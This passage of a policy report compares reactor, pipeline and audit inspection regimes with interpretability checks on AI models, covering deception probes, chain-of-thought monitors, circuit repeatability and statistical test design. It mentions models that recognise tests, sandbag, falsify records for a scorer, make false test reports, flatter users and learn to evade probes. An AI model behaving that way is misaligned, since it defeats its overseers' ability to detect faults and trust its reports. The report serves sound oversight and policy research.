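European countries instead combine trials on test pieces with a "technical justification", according to ENIQ's *European Methodology for Inspection Qualification* (2010), an overview from a network of nuclear operators. The justification is a file of evidence that the inspection should work, drawn from physics, modelling, laboratory studies and past use. Crutzen and colleagues explain that trials alone are not enough, since a good result on about 30 hidden flaws could be luck. A qualification body reviews both kinds of evidence and issues the certificates. The European approach can apply to any inspection method and any component, whereas Appendix VIII covers only ultrasound and certain components.

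The ENIQ network published the fifth edition of its rules, the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*, in 2026. Curtis, Walker and Atkinson write in *Inspection qualification and NDE reliability* that British regulators require qualification for the most safety-significant welds in nuclear plants. They caution that people often call a qualified system highly reliable, although it is very hard to be certain what that means.

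Tests of this kind do exclude people. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) reports that on average only 57% of ultrasonic examiners passed when they had to requalify to look for a certain type of corrosion crack in steel. There is also evidence of improvement. Data from the American qualification programme showed that inspectors could detect small fatigue cracks in some steels much better than assumed in an earlier part of the code.

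But in a later trial for the NRC, teams' performance again varied widely, and no technique measured the depth of flaws in welds between different metals as accurately as the ASME code requires. According to Sullivan and Anderson, EPRI held the American test results, and NRC staff could not review the database.

### What a flaw permits

Inspecting a reactor can also allow its operator to work under looser limits. Neutrons from the fuel gradually make the steel of the reactor vessel brittle, and sudden cooling could then turn an existing flaw into a crack through the wall. A 2010 American rule lets operators use less cautious limits on brittleness than the older ones if they analyse their ultrasonic inspection results and find few enough flaws.

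A table in the rule, reproduced by Sullivan and Anderson, permits up to 166.7 flaws per 1,000 inches of weld if they extend between 0.075 and 0.475 inches through the wall, with lower limits for the larger flaws in that range. The operator must assess any flaw above 0.475 inches individually.

At Beaver Valley Unit 2, a reactor in Pennsylvania, engineers went back to the stored data from a 1996 inspection and analysed them with newer methods. They counted 132 indications, compared with 99 the first time. Of these, 19 were in the most important zone, along 903 inches of weld. That gives

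19 ÷ 0.903 ≈ 21 flaws per 1,000 inches

This is far below the limit of 166.7. The true number could be higher, because some echoes might have come from stacks of tiny flaws that ultrasound could not separate. Even so, the operator and the regulator had agreed how to turn an inspection result into a decision about the plant. The case also shows the value of keeping raw data. If Halden stored the activations from its release tests, it could run next year's probe on them without recreating the tests.

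### Pipelines with room for a tool

Gas pipeline operators often inspect their pipes from the inside with a "smart pig", an instrumented device that travels through the pipe. One common type magnetises the steel and detects where the magnetic field leaks out, which happens where corrosion has thinned the wall. Many older pipelines had both valves too narrow and bends too tight for a pig to pass through.

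Section 192.150 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* (1970), as it stood in July 2026, requires companies to build each new transmission line so that an internal inspection device can pass through it. Transmission lines are the large pipes that carry gas to distribution centres and major users. The same requirement applies to any replacement pipe, valve or fitting in such a line. The section exempts station piping, lines that gather gas from wells, and pipes of a size for which nobody sells an inspection device.

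A pipeline operator that faces an emergency or an unforeseen construction problem can install a part that doesn't comply. It must petition the regulator within 30 days of discovering the problem, and if the regulator refuses, the operator has a year to modify the pipe.

This rule requires pipes that an inspection device, or pig, can pass through, but it doesn't require operators to run one. It dates from April 1994, according to *Pipeline Safety*, a notice from the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA. Congress didn't order periodic inspections of gas transmission lines until 2002, and the detailed rules followed in 2003. The industry therefore had almost a decade to build suitable pipes before regular inspection became compulsory.

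Under those later rules, operators must assess lines in "high consequence areas", broadly places where a rupture could hurt many people, and normally repeat the assessment at least every seven years. They can use a pig, a pressure test or another permitted method, as long as it suits the threats to that pipe. If they use a pig, the Code of Federal Regulations' *In-line inspection of pipelines* (2019) requires them to follow three industry standards, which cover the inspection system, the people who operate it and how they run it. Operators can check the results by digging up the pipe at some of the places the pig flagged and measuring the metal directly.

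A pipeline operator has up to 180 days after an assessment to gather enough information to decide whether a defect is a threat. For the worst defects, such as corrosion through more than 80% of the pipe wall, it must reduce the pressure or shut the line down until it repairs them. Lesser defects have later deadlines or need only monitoring.

Inspection rules can permit a method that cannot detect the relevant defect. In September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2011 report, the rupture began at a weld that had been defective since the pipe's installation in 1956. The company had assessed the line with a method that looked for external corrosion and could not detect that kind of flaw. Its records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, and a pig, a device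 that inspects a pipeline from the inside, could not have travelled through the line as built.

If a law let AI developers choose among approved methods, a company could make a similar mistake by relying on a chain-of-thought monitor to catch brief lies. It would meet its duty to inspect but learn little about its model's flaw.

### Accounts and auditors

A listed company has strong reasons to make its accounts look better than they are. An outside auditor examines them each year and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly presented. American standards require the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. This is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Auditors test samples, and a properly conducted audit can miss a carefully concealed fraud.

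A company pays its own auditor, so the rules try to protect the auditor's independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after it emerged that its accounts had hidden large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It also required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

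Section 404 of the Act concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its figures accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether these controls are effective and to publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to examine the controls and give a separate opinion. Smaller listed companies are exempt from section 404(b), as are many newly listed ones for their first few years.

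A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would let a material misstatement through. Management can't call the controls effective, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on them, which investors can read. The company can keep trading, but it usually fixes the weakness because investors, lenders and directors press it to, and because it must report again the following year.

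The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. In 2024 its staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they had reviewed the year before, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in at least one respect. The board chooses many of these audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across all audits. Most of the opinions may still have been correct. But the finding suggests that professional standards and strict independence rules do not guarantee a thorough inspection, and that auditors' own work needs to be inspected.

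An equivalent of section 404 for AI would make Halden's managers state each year whether their monitoring of their models works, and have an outsider test that statement. The outsider could do some of this without interpreting activations. They could put known cases of misconduct through Halden's monitor, count the alarms and check whether staff responded. But they would need criteria for what counts as effective. Accountants have had decades to develop such criteria, while Illinois's new yearly AI audit has no comparable standards.

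### What carries over to AI models

The nuclear trials strongly support testing interpretability methods before any law requires them. Engineers had followed the ASME procedure for years, and its weaknesses became clear only when many teams tried it on steel with known flaws. The UK sandbagging game had a similar design but only one blue team, compared with 50 teams in PISC II. AI research is roughly where reactor inspection was in the 1970s, when the first PISC trial produced a worrying result that its organisers did not regard as fully definitive.

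The choice of planted flaws matters as much as the number of teams. Success at finding bulky defects was weak evidence of an ability to find fatigue cracks. Tests on models instructed to lie may be equally weak evidence that a team can detect deception learned in training. A qualification test for AI would therefore need flaws that resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

Requiring every available tool would not help much either. Crutzen calculated from the PISC II data that two ultrasonic techniques working at different angles did about as well as four. Adding more would have raised performance by a few per cent but also led inspectors to reject sound steel. The two techniques worked well together because each could find defects the other tended to miss. By the same reasoning, a deception probe and a chain-of-thought monitor might be a better pair than two similar probes, because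 the probe can detect a brief lie and the monitor a long plan.

The pipeline rule suggests a modest early step. Before anyone has agreed which tools to use, a developer could keep its models' chains of thought readable and build its systems so that an outsider can record activations. This would be much easier to do for a new model than for a finished one. It would be useful even if today's probes proved disappointing, because better tools could be used later, just as a pipe built with gentle bends can take a better inspection pig.

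### Where the comparison fails

Engineers know to look for cracks, corrosion and bad welds in steel, and they can calculate roughly how large a crack a vessel can tolerate, so the NRC could write a table of permitted flaws. Nobody can write such a table for a language model, because researchers don't yet agree on a complete list of dangerous internal states and no formula converts a deception score of 0.8 into a probability of harm. A law could still require Halden to investigate a high score, but lawmakers would have no scientific basis for setting the score at which a model becomes unfit for release.

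The physical industries can also check whether an inspection was right. The PISC organisers cut their steel open, pipeline operators dig down to the pipe, and the NTSB could examine the broken disk under a microscope. In an auditing game, the red team knows what the flaw is because it created it. When a flaw arises by itself, researchers can sometimes get strong evidence from behaviour, as when further training brought back the abilities that Cedar had been hiding. But if a probe indicates deception and no later test confirms it, they can't tell whether the probe was wrong or the tests were too weak. Inspectors have no reliable way to improve if they never learn which of their alarms were false.

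A reactor vessel also changes slowly. American reactors start with a 40-year licence and can extend it by 20 years, so a procedure that qualifies for one type of weld can stay in use for decades. A probe fitted to one model's activations may not work on the next, and developers release new models every few months. If qualification took as long as it did for reactor vessels, the tested models would be obsolete before the rule came into force. A workable scheme would have to qualify the process for building and checking a probe, and require a short test on each new model. The European approach to nuclear inspection is closer to this than Appendix VIII is, because it allows a technical justification to use evidence from one case in another if the important conditions are the same.

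An AI model can learn during training to pass a probe, unlike a crack in a pipe, which can't change in response to the inspection tool. A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records for a scorer they imagined, and would presumably have adapted to a real one.

Financial audit is the best comparison on this point because companies do try to deceive their auditors. Auditors respond by asking banks and customers to confirm figures independently and by varying their tests so that managers can't predict them. AI auditors could vary their tests in the same way. Independent confirmation is harder to get, since a model's activations, chain of thought and answers all come from the same network. Records kept by other systems, such as a log of which tests ran, are closer to a bank's confirmation. Halden's customers could have used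 such a log to discover the false reports without access to the model.

Pilots can react to monitoring too, which is one reason flight data programmes promise not to punish them. That promise encourages people to report and discuss their mistakes, but there is little reason to think it would make a model easier to inspect. A similar promise might help with the people at Halden, who decide whether to run the probe, keep the scores and tell anybody about them.

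Inspection also depends on keeping parts of the test secret. The American nuclear programme keeps its test results secure, and its blind trials would be worthless if candidates knew where the flaws were. An AI qualification scheme would have to hide its test cases from both developers and auditors, and keep detailed descriptions of them out of the next models' training text.

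## What would make interpretability evidence good enough for a standard

A regulator can require ultrasonic inspection of reactor welds because engineers have tested how well inspectors find cracks. Nobody has tested probes, circuits or chain-of-thought monitors nearly as thoroughly, so companies under a duty to inspect could file unreliable evidence. A standard for interpretability evidence would have to require tests of at least five properties.

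| Property | What a standard would ask |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Would another competent analyst, given the same model and tool, reach the same conclusion? |
| Causal validity | Does the thing the tool found produce the behaviour, or only accompany it? |
| Detection and false alarm rates | What share of real flaws does the tool flag, and what share of sound cases does it flag wrongly? |
| Coverage | What could be wrong with the model that the tool would never flag? |
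| Transfer | Does a result on test models hold for the models that companies release? |

### Whether another analyst would agree

The most direct test of repeatability concerns circuits. In the August preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts using the same tool would write the same statement in the technical file that Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires.

Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a task that interpretability researchers have often studied. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" and should continue it with "Anna". To find the circuit responsible, an analyst scores each of the model's 32,491 internal connections by how much it matters to the answer and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

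The analyst has to make several choices along the way. Mahale varied seven of them:

- how to score the connections
- what to put in place of a connection when switching it off
- how to corrupt the sentence for comparison
- how to measure the circuit's performance
- how strict a cut-off to apply
- how to word the prompts
- which prompts to sample

Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. The options gave 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and the other 8,279 found no circuit that met the cut-off.

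A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the technical file. The statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale measured disagreement as the chance that two analyses picked at random yield different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Nine different statements appeared, and F was 73.2%. If all nine had been equally common, F would have been about 89%. The most common statement, with a share of 41.1%, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers, so the two contradict each other about where in the model the computation happens.

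Agreeing on one setting in advance would not help much. The measure of performance mattered most, but Mahale found that even among analyses that used the same measure, 59.4% of pairs disagreed. Fixing any other single setting lowered the disagreement by about three percentage points at most. Which prompts were sampled made almost no difference, so the disagreement came almost entirely from analysts' decisions rather than chance.

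The figure of 73.2% overstates the problem, because about 60% of the analyses produced circuits that few analysts would want to file. These circuits had either 10 connections or 10,000, the smallest and largest sizes in the study. The largest circuits take up nearly a third of the network and explain little, while the smallest got the answer right only about half the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. This is probably a fairer estimate of how often competent analysts would disagree about where the model does this task, but it is still above the 20% threshold that Mahale set in advance. Randomly drawn circuits of equal size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the methods do find something real.

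### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes a rule that a standards body could apply without deciding which analysis is correct. The company lists the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs the combinations and reports how far they agree. If π* is the share of the most common statement and α is the tolerated level of disagreement, the company may file the statement only if

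π* ≥ 1 − α

The share would have to reach 95%, 90% and 80% for tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. The evidence on GPT-2 small reached 41.1%. Mahale also tried a much vaguer statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, which could take only two forms. It also failed, at 72.9%.

The rule would stop companies from filing unstable evidence, but they could still file evidence with almost no content. All the circuits of 5,000 connections or more produced the same statement, so a company that used only circuits of that size would get a perfect score. However, randomly drawn circuits of 1,000 connections or more also produced only one statement, because a circuit that large touches every component of the model. The company's statement would be true of almost any large circuit. A standard would therefore also need to require a comparison with random circuits and a minimum accuracy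 for the circuit itself.

A company could also influence its score by how it writes the list of defensible choices. If it listed ten slight variants of its preferred method and only one of each rival method, the most common statement could make up a larger share of the results without being more reliable. It would be safer for the standards body to write the list and revise it as methods change.

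Mahale's single-author study tested one task on one small, old model. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not run the repeat when the preprint appeared. Larger models have more components, which could increase or reduce the disagreement. The study also covers only circuits. A deception probe or a chain-of-thought monitor might be much more repeatable, but somebody would have to measure that separately.

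There is some evidence from larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares the circuits found using four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool. The circuits overlapped at least as much with the paper's new scoring method as with the best existing one, and often more, so better tools can remove some of the instability.

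Rewording the prompts caused a problem that was harder to fix. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can use different circuits for the same task depending on the wording. If so, a company that had tested ten wordings could not promise that its explanation held for an eleventh.

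Researchers seldom publish this kind of uncertainty with their circuits, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Without adding much extra work, a standard could require analysts to repeat the analysis on fresh samples and reworded prompts, and report how much the result changed.

### Whether a behaviour has only one explanation

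Two analysts may disagree because their methods are poor, or because the behaviour has several equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated the second possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking for "A without B" or "B without A". These methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which steps the network uses.

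In one such network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had on average about 536 interpretations, in terms of logical steps, that fitted its activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible, and all of them met the criteria that researchers normally use. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network could be carrying them out. They found 159, with perfect matches for both algorithms. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

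Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can search a language model this way, so it isn't known how far the result applies to language models.

The closest thing to a reply is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input text while keeping the task fixed, and found that circuits made of different connections could perform the same function. If that happened in Mahale's study, the analysts had described one mechanism in different ways, and their disagreement matters less. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits seemed accurate when scored by the components that send signals,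 but accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points lower when scored at the finer level of individual connections.

Mahale answers this objection by comparing what the circuits did on individual sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This is a good answer for the smaller circuits, because circuits with the same function should fail on the same sentences. It is less convincing for the largest circuits, which agreed 92% of the time, because there are few errors to compare when two circuits are nearly always right.

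Whether a standard should demand a unique explanation depends on how people will use it. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that someone making a crude adjustment to a model can accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants a guarantee.

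If Halden uses its deception probe only to choose which coding sessions a human should review, it doesn't matter that another probe would rely on other activations, as long as Halden's probe picks the right sessions. Uniqueness matters a great deal if Halden tells a regulator that its assistant reports test results by looking them up in a log, but an equally good analysis indicates that the assistant guesses. The regulator would want to act differently depending on whether the assistant looks up the results or guesses them.

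Another option is to disclose the whole set of equally good explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, rather than one arbitrary member of it, as current methods do. A company could then file only what all the explanations have in common. That might be very little, but a regulator would at least know how much the evidence supported.

### Causes and correlations

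A repeatable explanation can still be wrong about causes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of claim and illustrates them with a model's refusals of harmful requests.

If activations in one layer predict when the model will refuse, an analyst may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, since something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the analyst may claim an effect on the prompts tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the change will work against new attacks. The most demanding claim is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it gave in. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable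 without controlled supervision.

Evidence can be strong at one level and much weaker at another. A probe that Basu and colleagues fitted to a medical model separated hazardous cases from benign ones very well, but changing the model's activations corrected only a minority of the missed hazards.

A standard could require evidence that fits the claim. If a tool is used as an alarm, a correlation is enough as long as the error rates are known. A company that says it has removed a flaw by editing the model should have to show the effect of the edit, including on prompts it didn't use to develop the edit. The kind of claim that needs the most evidence is an expert telling a court that one internal feature caused the wrong advice to one patient, and a judge should expect much more than a high probe score.

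Feature labels need the same caution. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such descriptions scored well even for random structure. The label "deception" might therefore score well for a feature that has nothing to do with deception.

### How many planted flaws a test needs

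A detection rate takes more cases to establish than most studies have had. Suppose a standard requires a tool to catch at least 90% of a certain kind of flaw, with 95% confidence. The examiners plant some flaws and the tool finds all of them. The risk is that the tool isn't good enough and was lucky. A tool that catches exactly 90% would find every one of n flaws with probability 0.9 to the power n:

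0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The tool has to find 29 flaws out of 29, because 29 is the smallest number that brings the chance of a lucky pass below 5%. If it misses one, it has to find 45 out of 46.

This is a hard test even for good tools. A tool that catches 95% of flaws on average would find all 29 only about 23% of the time, and one that catches 99% would do so about 75% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer but cost more.

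The false alarm rate must be tested separately, on sound models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, testers must run the tool on 59 sound models without a single false alarm, since 0.95 to the power 59 is about 0.049. That brings the total to 88 models for one kind of flaw, whereas the UK sandbagging game used ten, including those from its trial round.

The 29 flaws must also be separate cases. If examiners train one model to sandbag and ask it 29 questions, they have tested the tool on only one flaw. Training 29 models in the same way is better, but it mostly shows that the tool can detect flaws trained in that way.

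### What an alarm would mean

For whole models, as for Halden's coding sessions, the meaning of an alarm depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden flaw (an invented figure), and that a tool has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Then

P(flaw, given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

P(flaw, given no alarm) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

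About 17 out of 20 alarms would be false. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look at the model but would be a poor reason to ban the model. If a second test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability of a flaw would rise to about 77%. This figure assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same activations.

The clean result sounds reassuring mainly because the calculation assumed flaws are rare. A model had a 99% chance of being sound before inspection and a 99.9% chance after a clean result.

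If 10% of models had the flaw, an alarm would mean a 67% chance of a real problem. If only one in a thousand had it, the chance would be under 2%. Since nobody knows how common the flaw is in commercial models, a standard could set the required error rates and specify what a company must do after an alarm, such as running a different kind of test.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Examiners have to plant flaws because they need to know the right answers. They choose what each flaw looks like and usually create it by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a compact and unusual trace in the activations. A flaw that arises in ordinary training develops alongside everything else the model learns, and may be spread more thinly or appear only in rare situations. The origin of a flaw can affect how well tools detect it, since probes that do well on models instructed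 to deceive can do badly on models that have had some kinds of reward-based training.

Tests with planted flaws could also understate a tool's value. A red team that trains a model specifically to defeat detection may produce a flaw that is harder to find than most natural ones, so a tool that misses it might still be useful.

Collecting natural flaws as a remedy would introduce its own bias. Researchers can include a flaw only if somebody has found and confirmed it, usually because the model visibly misbehaved. The collection would be most likely to miss flaws that never show in behaviour, which are the strongest reason for inspecting activations.

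The size of this gap affects the calculation above. Suppose the tool is certified as catching 90% of flaws because it catches 90% of planted ones, but it catches only 30% of natural ones. With the same invented prior and false alarm rate, an alarm would mean about a 6% chance of a real flaw, and a clean result would leave a 0.7% chance instead of 0.1%.

A tool that works on one model may also fail on another. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often don't check whether a method works across different architectures, datasets and tasks. They also observe that many studies of language models look only at the prediction of a single next token, while people use models to write long answers. A standard could require the tool to be tested on a few flaws planted in every new model, to check whether results from earlier models still hold. This would not show whether the tool still worked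 on natural flaws.

Coverage is the hardest property to test, because examiners would have to count flaws that nobody has thought of. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, reports that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete. It suggests measuring the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit accounts for, much as statisticians report the share of variation in their data that a regression explains.

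Circuit researchers already use a measure of this sort, called faithfulness. Wu and colleagues define it by comparing how far the circuit's output and the full model's output shift when the prompt changes:

faithfulness = shift in the circuit's output / shift in the model's output

Suppose that replacing "books" with "book" in a prompt moves the model's preference for singular verbs by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6. Faithfulness is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But when the model's shift is tiny, the ratio can take extreme values that reveal little about the circuit, so a standard that set a minimum faithfulness would need a rule for such cases. Even perfect faithfulness covers only the behaviour and prompts the analyst chose. For example, a circuit that fully explained how Halden's assistant picks verbs would not show whether the assistant lies about its tests.

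The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake could also give a rough estimate of how many flaws an inspection has missed. Suppose two teams inspect a model independently. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are harder to find than others and both teams would tend to miss them. The estimate also fails if the teams use the same tools, because the tools would miss the same flaws for both.

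### What the standards bodies have produced

The official standards for the AI Act do not yet address these questions. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, to write harmonised standards on topics including risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the standards in progress as covering high-risk systems, so they would not give Halden a protocol for testing a general-purpose model under Article 55.

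The first of them appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Because the standard concerns a company's procedures, an auditor could use it to ask whether the company had a process for choosing and checking its tests, but not to find out how many deceptive models a probe would miss.

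Requirements for interpretability would fit better in the standards on transparency and human oversight. Both were still in development in July, along with a framework for assessing conformity, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. A companion standard on logging went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives its expected publication date as 30 May 2027. The high-risk rules were postponed partly because the standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

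CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up their work on standards. Under an exceptional measure from October 2025, they can skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it goes well. They then leave comments from that consultation for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. A draft that accepted circuit evidence without any test of repeatability might therefore be published unchanged, even if someone objected. Outsiders may also find the work hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

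The international committee run by ISO and IEC is further along with AI standards in general. By July 2026 it had published 44 and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. The closest to this subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability. The committee is also working on a series on AI testing and on guidance for conformity assessment schemes. None of the main titles mentions probes, circuits or chain-of-thought monitoring.

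The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists being "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes the more specific principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. A fluent but invented explanation would not meet that principle. Neither document sets a pass mark or a number of test cases.

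### Who could check the evidence

An auditor of interpretability evidence would need to understand activations, know how to design a statistical trial, and be independent of the developer. Few organisations meet all three requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Such a body could check that Halden had followed its own procedure for running the probe, but checking whether the probe works takes different expertise. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability methods require a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software.

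Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, are more hopeful. They expect certification bodies to run standardised tests that alter parts of a model to check that its circuits behave consistently from one version to the next. Insurers and large customers could then rely on the results. The findings on reworded prompts make this look premature, because a certifier would first have to establish that there is a single circuit to follow. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny, and accept that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not yet exist at scale.

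Developers' interpretability teams have the most experience, but they cannot be independent judges of their employers' models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, research organisations such as METR and some university groups are better placed to judge independently. The UK game showed that experience does not guarantee good judgement, so an AI scheme could follow the nuclear industry and test each team on hidden models before letting it certify anything. If a team uses a language model to read transcripts, the test would have to include that model.

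Someone would also have to make the test models. A public institute could plant flaws in open-weight models and keep the details secret. For the largest commercial models, only the developer has the weights and computing power to do this. An auditor would have to either rely on the developer for test cases that the developer is not supposed to know, or work inside the company with enough access to train the test models itself.

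## The argument for a duty, premise by premise

A good standard would help a regulator judge how far to trust an inspection, but a government could adopt one and still leave companies free not to inspect. The case for obliging them rests on five premises:

1. Behavioural tests can miss serious faults, especially when a model recognises a test.
2. Inspecting a model's reasoning adds information that the tests don't provide.
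3. Companies that hold the tools can use them at an acceptable cost.
4. Competition makes voluntary inspection unreliable.
5. A legal duty would lead to more inspection, and better inspection, than companies would carry out anyway.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who thought each was 80% likely and independent of the others should think there is only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five are true. In practice the premises are not fully independent, since a tool that finds real faults is also one that a law could usefully require. Still, a weak fifth premise could defeat the argument even if the first four were sound.

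### Tests that a model can recognise

Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The questioner might learn something from the answer but wouldn't rely on it.

There is evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The human baseline was 0.92.

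Suppose a coding assistant makes a false report in 1% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 0.1% of test sessions. If its developer ran 1,000 of them, the chance of seeing no false report at all would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the assistant could recognise tests, the developer's chance of missing the fault would rise from 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, to more than a third.

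However, a model might recognise a test and still behave as usual. Developers can also improve their tests, for example by replaying real sessions. In the UK sandbagging game, the best method was further training, which involved no inspection of reasoning.

These are fair points, but better tests have limits too. Replaying ordinary sessions may not include the rare situation in which a model would misbehave. Further training worked in the UK game because the auditors knew the correct answers to the test questions, but nobody knows the correct answer to whether a model would betray its user. Models have also acted on beliefs about how they would be scored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records for a check that apparently did not exist. In April 2025, Amodei could still write that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world conditions.

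Tests can miss faults even when a model isn't hiding anything. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models at the time, because it made the model too eager to please users. The company only discovered how serious the problem was after release.

### The Open-Box Fallacy

Konrad and colleagues agree that behavioural tests are brittle. They also accept what they call the open-box principle, that evidence about a model's internals is relevant to deciding whether anyone may use it. But they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition. A hospital might safely use a model it doesn't understand for a narrow task where doctors can check every answer. Even a model that everyone understood could be unfit for use if nobody monitored it or took responsibility for its mistakes.

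As part of their case, Konrad and colleagues argue that a model's abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved the speed and quality of work on many tasks. On one complex managerial task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who did not. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission should apply to a particular use of a model. A general account of how the model works would not show which uses are safe.

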